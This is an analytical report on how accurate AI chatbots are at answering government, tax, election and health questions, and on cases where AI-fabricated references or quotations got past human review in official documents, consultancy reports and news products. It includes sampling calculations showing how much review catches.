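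The people who run such a service can instead correct the source pages before anyone asks a question, try out the system on test questions, read a sample of past conversations, and look into the ones that software or users have flagged.

### One question on its way through GOV.UK Chat

In May 2026 LITRG asked the chatbot whether someone with a pension of £33,000 would have to repay their winter heating payment. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes what happens to a question like this.

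A filter screens the user's message and blocks inappropriate requests. A router then classifies the message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that official guidance can answer. The system searches GOV.UK for sections with a similar meaning and ranks current, authoritative pages higher. A language model writes an answer from those sections alone and cites them. If they cover only part of the question, the model is supposed to give a partial answer. A second filter checks the answer before the user sees it.

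The answer began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is right only if the pension is the person's sole income, because the charge applies when total taxable income exceeds £35,000. Someone who also earned £3,000 in rent would owe the money. The answer later suggested checking total income and linked to the right guidance, but LITRG worries that people will stop reading after the first line.

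The filters seem to work much better against abuse than against this kind of mistake. During two public pilots, users tried 508 times to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful reply, and the Government Digital Service reports that the safeguards stopped every attempt. The US health department's nutrition chatbot did far worse. 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* found that it also answered a question about the most nutritious part of the human body. A filter can recognise such a question from its wording, but the wording of the winter fuel question doesn't show that the person has a second income.

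The Government Digital Service is considering showing the first part of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, because users would like faster answers. It acknowledges that it would have to redesign some safeguards to do this. Otherwise, a person could read a confident "No" before any software had checked the sentence that qualifies it.

### Tests, graders and monitoring

The Government Digital Service evaluates the chatbot in three ways. Whenever developers change the system, they run automated tests against questions with known answers, and another language model grades some of the results. Content designers and subject experts read conversation logs and mark answers against a quality framework. Once the chatbot is live, software monitors it continuously and flags possible problems for a person to review. Specialists from the government's AI Security Institute also tried to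 make the chatbot give answers it shouldn't.

The team measures an answer's completeness separately from its accuracy, which is sensible because reviewers and software miss omissions more often than other errors.

Finding an error doesn't necessarily lead to a quick correction. GOV.UK Chat covers hundreds of thousands of pages, and its team writes that it can't make one-off fixes for particular questions because every improvement has to work across the whole system. A newspaper editor can simply change a wrong date, but the team has to get the source page rewritten or adjust the search, the instructions or the model, and then test everything again. The chatbot can keep giving the wrong answer in the meantime.

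### What "90% accurate" covers

Measured accuracy across all topics rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. The Government Digital Service counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the requirements for content published on GOV.UK. Many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. An inaccurate answer is therefore not necessarily dangerous, and the published figures don't show how many were.

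The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. Out of 100 such questions, about 79 would get an accurate answer, nine an inaccurate one and 12 no answer. If most of the 15,000 early questions were in scope, roughly 1,300 got an answer that fell short of the standard.

It isn't clear which answers the 90% is based on. In the first pilot, on the web, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and staff graded 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. In the second, in the app, 641 people asked 2,670 questions, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 of them. The accuracy scores combine experts' judgements with automated ones, in unstated proportions. The proportions matter because a language model that grades another can make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine models did.

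The satisfaction figures are weaker evidence. In a follow-up survey, 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. Those percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 responses the team analysed in the app pilot, so the margin of error is probably about 13 points either way. Users who received a plausible wrong answer would presumably have said they were satisfied too.

LITRG's own test covered common tax questions. When asked whether £5,000 in bank interest meant filing a tax return, the chatbot correctly explained that the threshold was £10,000 and that other circumstances might still require a return. When asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, it said no. But the tax authority generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could face a large bill with no sale proceeds to pay it.

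LITRG found accuracy below 90% on its tax questions, but it didn't publish a figure and acknowledged that its sample was much smaller. Both results could easily be right, because tax rules are full of conditions and an average across all topics includes many simpler questions, such as how to renew a passport. But tax is one of the three subjects people ask GOV.UK Chat about most, along with benefits, and driving and transport.

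### How much a sample can find

If experts grade n randomly chosen answers and find a share p correct, the true share will be within this margin about 95% of the time:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 90% of 1,084 answers are correct, the margin of error is 1.8 percentage points, so the true figure would be between about 88% and 92%. A sample of that size is large enough to show that a rise from 76% to 90% is more than luck, but it gives a much less precise figure for a single topic. Suppose 54 of the 1,084 answers were about benefits for carers and 70% of those were correct. The true figure for that topic could be anywhere from 58% to 82%, and the overall average would hardly reveal the problem.

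Rare errors are even harder to catch by grading a sample. If the chatbot gives a wrong appeal deadline once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 1,084 has about a 10% chance of including that mistake (1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,084). To have a 95% chance of seeing it, experts would have to grade about 30,000 answers, which is more than the number of questions users asked in both pilots combined.

Even if a sample of n answers contains no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 1,084 answers, that is one in 360. At that rate, about 40 of the first 15,000 questions would get dangerous answers.

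Test questions have the same limits, and a public body with few staff may not be able to grade many of them. NBC News reported in January 2026 that Alaska's courts had spent more than a year on a chatbot for people settling a relative's estate, a project planned to take three months. An early version suggested seeking legal help from alumni of Alaska's law school, which does not exist. The team wrote 91 test questions but cut the list to 16 because grading the answers took too long. If a chatbot answers all 16 correctly, its error rate on similar questions could still be as high as 17%, compared with about 3% if it answers all 91 correctly. Delaying the launch probably protected people more than the final test did.

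A chatbot can also answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. De la Fuente and colleagues saw models state a voting rule correctly in one response and get it wrong in another. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in 20, testers who ask it once will probably miss the error. They would have to ask about 60 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

#### How many people get the wrong answer first

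Once a service is running, staff can read a fixed share of its answers every day. If they read a random 1%, a particular mistake will reach 100 people, on average, by the time it appears in the sample. A rarer mistake takes longer to appear, but the average is the same. At 100,000 questions a day, an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers would take about ten days to appear. At 300 questions a day, it would take about nine years. If staff notice only half of the errors they read, a mistake will reach 200 people, on average, by the time they notice it.

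Staff can catch mistakes on high-stakes topics much sooner by concentrating their checks there. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 daily questions concern appeals, debts or stopped benefits. Reading 20% of those answers takes the same effort as reading 1% of all answers, since both come to 1,000 a day. At 20%, a mistake on one of these topics would reach about five people before it appeared in the sample. Staff would then have to find mistakes on other topics by other means, such as complaints.

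Complaints reveal only the errors that users notice. The pensioner with rental income would find out when the tax bill came, perhaps a year later, and might not connect it with the chatbot. LITRG advises people to take screenshots of the chatbot's answers, which would at least give them a record. It also reminds them that they, not the chatbot, are responsible for complying with the rules. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act would not change this for answers given to one person, because it covers only published text.

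### Election answers in 2026

People in the United States also ask commercial chatbots about elections, and no election office has approved the answers. It is uncertain how many people do this. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an October survey by the Pew Research Center in which 8% of voters had used a chatbot for election information. In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, two in five Americans had used AI to look up such information.

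Several groups tested these answers before the November midterms. Their error rates range from about 6% to 90%, largely because they counted different things.

de la Fuente and colleagues, whose findings on voting rules came up earlier, collected 2,400 answers for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Besides the ordinary voter questions, they asked five for each state that contained a false or misleading claim, for example about voting machines. A language model first compared each ordinary answer with a prepared one and listed possible faults, and seven analysts then made the decisions. They marked an answer as incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline, be turned away or have a ballot rejected.

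The chatbots did much better with false claims than with ordinary questions, refuting 91% of the false claims in English. Journalists and officials have written much more about old election rumours than about a changed rule on who may witness a Minnesota absentee ballot, so a model has more to draw on when responding to the rumours.

For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) of *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides in October. They report that 48% of the guides didn't give the address's congressional district, and that 22% of those that did gave the wrong one. The 48% counts only omissions, although Wilkins describes it as an error rate. About 11% of all the guides named a wrong district (0.52 × 0.22), and 59% either named a wrong district or left it out.

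ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity gave the fewest wrong districts, but only because they usually didn't name a district at all. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the answer rate, and GOV.UK Chat's developers deserve credit for publishing both.

Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers the largest collection, 151,872 answers from seven AI platforms about voting and candidates in 63 closely fought contests. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes NPR's reporting on the study and gives the results for answers about how to vote. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes an earlier study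 by Forum AI, which used the broadest definition of failure.

| Study | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | An error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline | 5.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Any outdated or inaccurate answer about how to vote | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | A wrong congressional district | About 11% |
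| Schaul and Duncan | A wrong or missing congressional district | About 59% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues (English) | Outdated or contradicted by the prepared answer | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues (English) | The same, or missing something a voter needs | 29% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | An error, bias or poor choice of sources | 90% |

The 5.9% figure comes closest to measuring harm, although nobody tracked what voters did. The results for outdated or wrong answers about voting procedures are fairly close, at 12% and 13.9%, even though the researchers used different questions and chatbots.

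Accuracy varies widely between chatbots. In the study for Innovating for the Public Good, Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. De la Fuente and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 89% of the ordinary English questions accurately and completely, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. They tested free versions and asked each question once, so small differences between models mean little, but GPT-5.5's lead of at least 25 percentage points is large.

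Chatbots' answers to election questions have probably improved since the previous presidential election. In AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), expert raters judged 40% of the answers harmful and 39% incomplete. That study used different raters, questions and definitions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a comparable audit of unreviewed health answers, but that test of five chatbots is from February 2025 and already old.

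#### Tracing errors to their source

Some of these errors began on other websites. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it relied on a small site with largely AI-generated content. The site's owner, who told Schaul and Duncan he was "just a guy with a laptop", has since corrected the error. GOV.UK Chat avoids this problem by using only official guidance, which general chatbots don't do. When the Open Data Institute compared general chatbots' answers to more than 22,000 invented questions with GOV.UK, most were accurate, but a minority were seriously wrong. One model, for example, answered that an ex-partner's name could go on a child's birth certificate only with a court order. Accuracy fell when the researchers made the models answer more briefly.

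Better official pages would fix only some errors. All six chatbots did fairly badly on Arizona, with its outdated signature deadline, which de la Fuente and colleagues take as a sign that up-to-date information was hard to find. On Ohio's rules, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83% across the chatbots. The better models evidently could find and interpret those rules, so developers need to improve the weaker ones.

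OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged for a non-profit group, Democracy Works, to supply reliable voting information, but their chatbots still made significant errors in the *Post*'s test. After the newspaper contacted the companies, Amazon paused its Alexa assistant's voter guides, and OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT responded. In effect, two reporters did the review less than two weeks before Election Day, after the chatbots had been released.

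New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners is an older example. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in New York. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings, and for nearly two years the main safeguard was a notice telling people to check the answers themselves. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut it down.

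### America.gov and the choice of sources

The US government launched its own general chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that it bases its answers on official government sources and was developed with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. At launch it could answer questions but wasn't connected to the agencies' services.

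On the first day, the chatbot answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election by citing official assessments, which had found no fraud on a scale that changed the outcome. A day later, it answered the same question by saying that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026). Legum calls this censorship. The Straits Times reported that it was unclear whether officials had changed the settings, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) found that some users got answers to such questions while others got refusals.

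A chatbot's answers can change for millions of people overnight without leaving a public record. When an editor rewrites a web page, others can compare the old version with the new one, but outsiders can spot a change in a chatbot's answers only if they have asked the same questions before. It would be inexpensive and useful for an independent group to check for changes by asking the chatbot a fixed set of questions every day.

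Health answers are harder to check. Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects and found both right and wrong answers (Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). The chatbot's health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who said on launch day that AI could free people from "medical tyranny". Testing whether an answer agrees with its official source, as the British team does, works only when the source is sound. If an agency publishes a false statement about a vaccine, a chatbot that repeats it will pass the test. Both graders and human reviewers need independent medical evidence to catch the error.

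### When an unchecked answer is worth having

The strongest argument for unreviewed answers is that many people would otherwise get none. GOV.UK Chat is available overnight, and some people in the pilots said it had saved them a phone call. People can also ask it questions in ordinary words, without knowing which of 80,000 pages they need. Commercial chatbots give help that no election office would offer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who asked Claude for links to progressive groups and for strategic voting options. Claude described each race and recommended a candidate for mayor.

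Helpline staff make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would ask them and the chatbot the same questions. The Government Digital Service compares its chatbot with other AI assistants, but that comparison doesn't show whether people are better off than they were when they phoned a helpline.

Such a comparison would have to include right answers, wrong answers and questions left unanswered, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 people have a question, and 60 of them get through to a helpline that is right 95% of the time. Then 57 get a right answer, three get a wrong one and 40 get none. With GOV.UK Chat's published rates, about 79 get an accurate answer, nine get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. The chatbot gives 22 more people a right answer and six more a wrong one. On these figures, it does more good overall unless a wrong answer does nearly four times as much harm as a right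 one does good.

The same chatbot can be a good idea for some questions and a bad one for others. A wrong answer about an opening time or a list of documents is unlikely to do much harm, but one about the gift of a house easily could, since someone who got no answer might have asked an accountant before signing anything.

Warnings do little to close that gap. In the *Post*'s test, chatbots usually mentioned that their voter guides might be wrong, but often only after hundreds of words of confident detail. Jevin West of the University of Washington told the newspaper that such disclaimers have limited effect. He preferred the separate links to verified information that ChatGPT and Claude add to many election answers. But chatbots don't always send voters to the right place. In tests from late 2025 and early 2026, two AI platforms directed voters to their state's official election website less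 than half the time, according to States United Democracy Center (2026).

A fixed answer is safer for common high-stakes questions. Experts could write one on repaying winter fuel payments that begins, "It depends on your total taxable income", gives the £35,000 threshold and lists what counts as income. The chatbot would have to send it whenever someone asked about repayment. The router in GOV.UK Chat already sorts messages by type, so it should be able to sort some by subject too, though it would sometimes misclassify a badly worded question.

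Fixed text can't resolve a case that depends on personal details, such as that of a self-employed carer with a part-time job. The chatbot can now ask a clarifying question when a message is ambiguous, which might have revealed the pensioner's rental income. When such questions aren't enough, the user needs to talk to a person. Some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records, and the Government Digital Service plans eventually to connect users with departmental staff in the same chat.

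Handovers are difficult because there could be so many of them. If the helplines' 100,000 daily enquiries all moved to the chatbot and it passed on a fifth of them, staff would have 20,000 conversations a day, many of them long. That is still far fewer than before, and they would be the ones where staff knowledge matters most. But if the government cuts helpline jobs as soon as the chatbot reduces the number of calls, there could be nobody to answer the people with the riskiest questions.

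## Published errors that passed or skipped human review

Some official documents cite invented sources, even though a government department can take weeks to check a document before publishing it. On 10 April 2026, South Africa published a draft national policy on AI for public comment. Sixteen days later the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because its reference list included works that don't exist. In Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), Malatsi says the most plausible explanation is that the draft included AI-generated citations "without proper verification".

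People rely less on a draft policy than on a letter about their benefits, but South Africans had until June to comment on this draft, and anyone who tried to check its evidence would have been looking for articles that don't exist.

### A reference list that nobody checked

Many people read the draft AI policy before it was published. Malatsi says he gave the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first version onwards, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026). Cabinet then approved the draft for publication, as *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (SAnews, 2026) reports. *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) takes its title from Malatsi's account of what went wrong. The reviewers had discussed the policy but had not checked its sources.

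Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, an account of a parliamentary hearing in May, describes an 86-page AI policy document with 67 references, at least six of which the news site News24 identified as fictitious. At the hearing, the department's director-general said that two officials had since admitted using ChatGPT to edit the document without declaring it. She also attributed the references to a Chilean document translated from Spanish, but would not confirm that it had contained the fictitious ones.

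Looking up all 67 references would have taken less than six hours at five minutes each. Checking ten at random would have given about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the six, and checking 20 would have raised the chance to 89%.

Malatsi told MPs that a major concern was that the officials hadn't disclosed using AI. Disclosure would have helped, because a reviewer who knows that ChatGPT edited a text has a reason to look up its references. But a reviewer can find out that an article doesn't exist without knowing who or what made it up. Automation bias is also a poor explanation, because people who didn't know about the AI were trusting their colleagues rather than the AI. MPs doubted that two officials could account for a failure that had got through every stage of approval, and Malatsi conceded that the department had "a systems challenge" as well as a problem with people.

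A second case supports the MPs. At about the same time, South Africa's home affairs department suspended two officials after finding AI-invented references in a white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, the news site TechCentral reports. Cabinet had approved that document too. Because two departments made the same mistake within weeks, the more likely cause is a missing step in how government clears documents.

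The communications department has since appointed seven unpaid outside experts, whose tasks include assessing the new draft's evidence and references. The department is also writing internal rules on declaring and verifying AI output. The new draft has slipped from January to March 2027, so nobody can yet tell whether these measures work. In November, the officials rewriting it told MPs they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026).

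### A check that looked for broken links

The consultancy Deloitte had reviewers who were supposed to compare AI output with its sources. In July 2025 it delivered a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. The department paid A$440,000 for the report and put it on its website. According to Newsday (2025), the report cited nonexistent research and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

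Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance later released as *FOI 25-26/084* (2025). Shortly before delivery, its staff used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They regarded both tasks as publishing chores. For the citations, they gave the tool their full list of sources, the draft citations and a style guide. A tool told to complete a citation can fill a gap with plausible but false details, so the result needs a fact-check even if the task seems to be only formatting.

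The letter, dated 2 September, says that staff reviewed the output and that the review "corrected some errors", though not all. When Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department on 14 October, it said that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts can be true if the review was careless. But the first suggests that Deloitte needs a better review process, while the second suggests that it already had a good one that staff did not follow.

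Emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025) show that the department also looked at the footnotes. Three days before the final report was due, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "initial formatting issues", of which nine were broken web links and three concerned page numbers. The invented books and articles that journalists later asked about had no links in their footnotes, so checking for broken links could not have found them. The European Commission's guidelines would not count this kind of check as human review. In fairness to the official, the department was the client and had paid Deloitte to get the facts right.

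On 22 August the *Australian Financial Review* asked about several of the report's sources. Deloitte told the department the same day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and the reference list. Five days later the newspaper's reporter raised a court case cited in the report. The report quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's order that has no such paragraphs, and it misspelled the judge's name. Deloitte had rechecked the report knowing that it contained invented sources, but missed this invented quotation in the main text.

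The same release includes an undated check of every reference, apparently by the department. It has about 140 entries for the final report and marks about a third of them for review. In around 20 cases, the checker couldn't find the source or concluded that it didn't exist. Many of the other marked entries had small errors that people also made long before AI, such as a misspelled name or a superseded edition. Even this careful check was inconsistent, as it marked one 2025 Act as accurate in the list for Deloitte's shorter companion document but marked the same Act for review in the list for the main report.

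Some of Deloitte's replacement references may not support the text that cites them. For example, Deloitte replaced a nonexistent article on choice and responsibility in social security with a real one by the same author about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office, plus a general article on regulation. The new references exist, but the sentence was written with a different source in mind, so a reviewer would still have to check whether they support it.

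Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed an independent review of the whole report. The review led to corrected citations and a revised summary of the court case, while Deloitte stood by its findings and recommendations, according to a second set of emails (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, *Documents released under FOI*, 2025). The review was more thorough than the one-day check in August, which is some evidence that a separate reviewer with more time finds more errors, though it doesn't show that Deloitte's ordinary reviews have improved.

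### A supplement that three organisations passed on

On 18 May 2025, readers of the *Chicago Sun-Times* got a 64-page summer guide that recommended 15 books. In an apology that Logan quotes on a writers' forum, the paper's chief executive, Melissa Bell, said ten of the titles and descriptions were false. One was a novel called *Nightshade Market*, which its supposed author said she had not written and would not write.

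Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that a freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, produced the guide's list with AI and didn't check the results. King Features, a content distributor, sold the section to the *Sun-Times*, and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also carried it. Bell acknowledged that the *Sun-Times* published the section without a review by the editorial team, according to Fox News.

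The newspaper could rely on the established supplier that sold it the finished product, and the supplier could rely on the professional it had hired. Buscaglia normally did check, according to PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert*, but "totally missed it" this time. Bell was asked in 2024 whether to keep running these sections. In a passage Telander quotes in *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism*, Bell writes that she "didn't deeply investigate the editions" and quickly agreed, to avoid losing the revenue.

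The Chicago Sun-Times first responded that the list was "not editorial content" and that its newsroom had neither created nor approved it, according to Mediaite's *Chicago Sun-Times Apologizes to Readers for AI-Created Summer Reading List*. This was accurate, but the lack of newsroom approval was the problem. Readers who see the newspaper's name at the top of the page assume its editors stand behind the content. A health service that buys leaflets or web articles from a supplier is in the same position, but an error there could do more harm than a listing for a nonexistent novel, because readers might act on a wrong dose.

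### Testers who could not stop the release

In December 2025, *The Washington Post* launched podcasts that AI writes and voices for each listener, even though most of the sample scripts had failed human review. Tani (2025), in *'Iterate through'*, reports from an internal review that testers rated between 68% and 84% of the scripts unpublishable in each of three rounds before the launch. According to the review, small changes to the AI's instructions were unlikely to help much. The product team still recommended releasing the podcasts, with a label saying that they were a work in progress and might contain errors.

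Tani (2025), in *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, reports that staff found misattributed and invented quotations within 48 hours of the podcasts' launch. Some episodes also presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own. One editor wrote to colleagues, "If we were serious we would pull this tool immediately."

The failure rates overstate how many scripts were seriously wrong, because the testers were told to fail a script when in doubt. But even if nine out of ten failures were trivial, 7% to 8% of the scripts would still have had a serious fault. The testers could evidently spot bad scripts but lacked the power to reject them.

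The *Post* answered that companies develop digital products this way, that it had clearly labelled the podcasts as a beta version, and that it would continue, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*. A trial release is a reasonable way to learn whether people like a feature, but it is much worse for finding invented quotations, because someone listening on the way to work has no article to check them against and the person misquoted may never hear the episode.

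Nobody can read every episode in advance if each listener gets a different one. The newspaper could instead have an editor approve one short script per article and let the software choose and arrange the approved scripts. That would make episodes less personalised, but the number of checks would depend on how many articles the paper publishes rather than how many people listen.

### The corrected draft that stayed in the office

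An uncorrected version can also go out after a reviewer has corrected the errors. The best-documented example is a legal filing rather than public information, but an advice service could send out the wrong version of a letter in the same way.

In 2026 a Florida lawyer filed a petition full of false citations. He told the appeal court that he usually had AI research and write a first draft, then verified every citation himself. He said he had done so this time and removed the fakes, but had made his final edits in the wrong file and submitted the AI's original. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal held that this didn't excuse him and referred him to the state bar. Only the lawyer's word supports his account, and the court called the checking "alleged".

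The judges also read the version he said he had meant to file. It left out the decisions, going back to at least 1979, under which the court had no jurisdiction to hear his petition. If his account is true, he had caught the invented cases but not this omission.

Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, uses this case to argue that an approval should apply to one specific version, so that any later change is visible. A publishing system could enforce this automatically by refusing to release a file that differs from the approved one. This would prevent the accident described here with very little effort, though it wouldn't improve the review itself.

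Hopkins also describes *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had never worked on them. Readers could not tell this from the transcripts. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and then contacted the transcriber. Similarly, an editor who receives an AI-written article with quotations but no recording of the interview can't check the quotations by rereading the article.

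### How the errors came to light

| Case | Who noticed | When | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's AI policy | News24 | 15 days after publication | Policy withdrawn, two officials suspended, new draft about 11 months later than the first |
| Deloitte's report | A university researcher, who alerted the press | Newspaper asked about it seven weeks after the report's date | Partial refund (the department had asked for A$97,587) |
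| Summer reading list | Readers | Within two days | Writer fired, public apology |
| *Washington Post* podcasts | The paper's own testers and staff | Before release, and again within 48 hours | Criticism from its own journalists |

Fortune (2025) reports that King Features said it had fired the writer. All the consequences listed in the table fell on the people and organisations responsible for the text. None of these reports identifies a reader who lost money, missed a deadline or came to harm, and an error in public information that did hurt someone might be very different from the errors listed here.

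Outsiders found three of the four problems. Mistakes that organisations catch before publication seldom reach the newspapers, so this count doesn't show that organisations rarely find their own. Suppose one ministry catches 95 of 100 invented references and publishes the other five, while another checks nothing and publishes all five that its AI produces. Both could end up with five embarrassing headlines, and press reports would not show that the first ministry had caught most of its errors.

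Journalists are also more likely to report errors that are easy to prove. Anyone can search for a book title and show that the book doesn't exist. It is harder for outsiders to notice a wrong earnings limit in a letter to one carer, and harder still to notice a missing exception. Invented references therefore probably make up a smaller share of the errors reviewers miss than these cases suggest.

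Other consultancies have had similar trouble. Ghani, an accounting manager, lists a Deloitte report in Canada, a report that EY Canada recalled in May 2026, and a KPMG International report in which the firm GPTZero identified fabrications in June 2026. According to one investigation, as many as 60% of the references in the EY report were invented. The EY report also contradicted itself in a way that a careful reader could have noticed without checking any sources. Its summary valued the whole market for loyalty points at more than US$200 billion and said 30% to 50% of the points were unused, but later pages valued the unused points alone at more than US$200 billion.

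Ghani thinks such reports were almost certainly reviewed, and that reviewers missed the errors because their methods are meant to catch human mistakes, such as miscalculations, and because reviewers trust the machine. The Deloitte emails fit the first reason quite well, but the second is harder to support, and the South African case counts against it.

### How often people got it wrong before AI

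Starting in November 2022, the technology news site CNET published 77 short finance articles that an AI tool had drafted and its editors had reviewed. One article gave the first-year earnings on $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest as $10,300, when the right figure is $300. After other journalists pointed out mistakes, CNET audited all 77 articles in January 2023, attached corrections to 41 of them and paused the tool.

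CNET corrected 53% of the AI-written stories. Its editor-in-chief at the time, Connie Guglielmo, wrote that only a small number needed substantial correction and that others had minor faults such as transposed numbers or incomplete company names. CNET didn't publish the now-obsolete tool's original drafts, so outsiders can't tell how many errors CNET's editors had already removed.

Articles written by people also had many errors before language models existed. In a study of 14 American newspapers published in 2005, the journalism researcher Scott Maier asked people cited in local news and feature stories to look for mistakes in them. They found at least one in 61% of the stories, all of which had passed through ordinary newsrooms with editors. Some complaints concerned emphasis or missing context, which a reporter might reasonably dispute, but others concerned plain facts.

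The two percentages measure different things. CNET's editors were auditing their own work under public pressure, and counted what they thought needed correcting. Maier relied on people who knew the events first-hand and could notice errors that no editor would, such as a wrong job title. A CNET article on savings accounts has no such witness. The comparison still undermines the idea that a published error proves AI was to blame, or that an AI-assisted newspaper should be judged against an error-free one.

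Corrections are an even poorer guide to the number of errors. In a later study of ten newspapers, Maier found that they had corrected fewer than 2% of the stories with factual errors. If newsrooms still correct so few errors, a newspaper that uses AI and prints few corrections may just have few readers who complain. A fairer test would be to send Maier's questions to people named in stories that AI drafted and editors checked, and to people named in stories that reporters wrote themselves, without telling either group how the stories were written.
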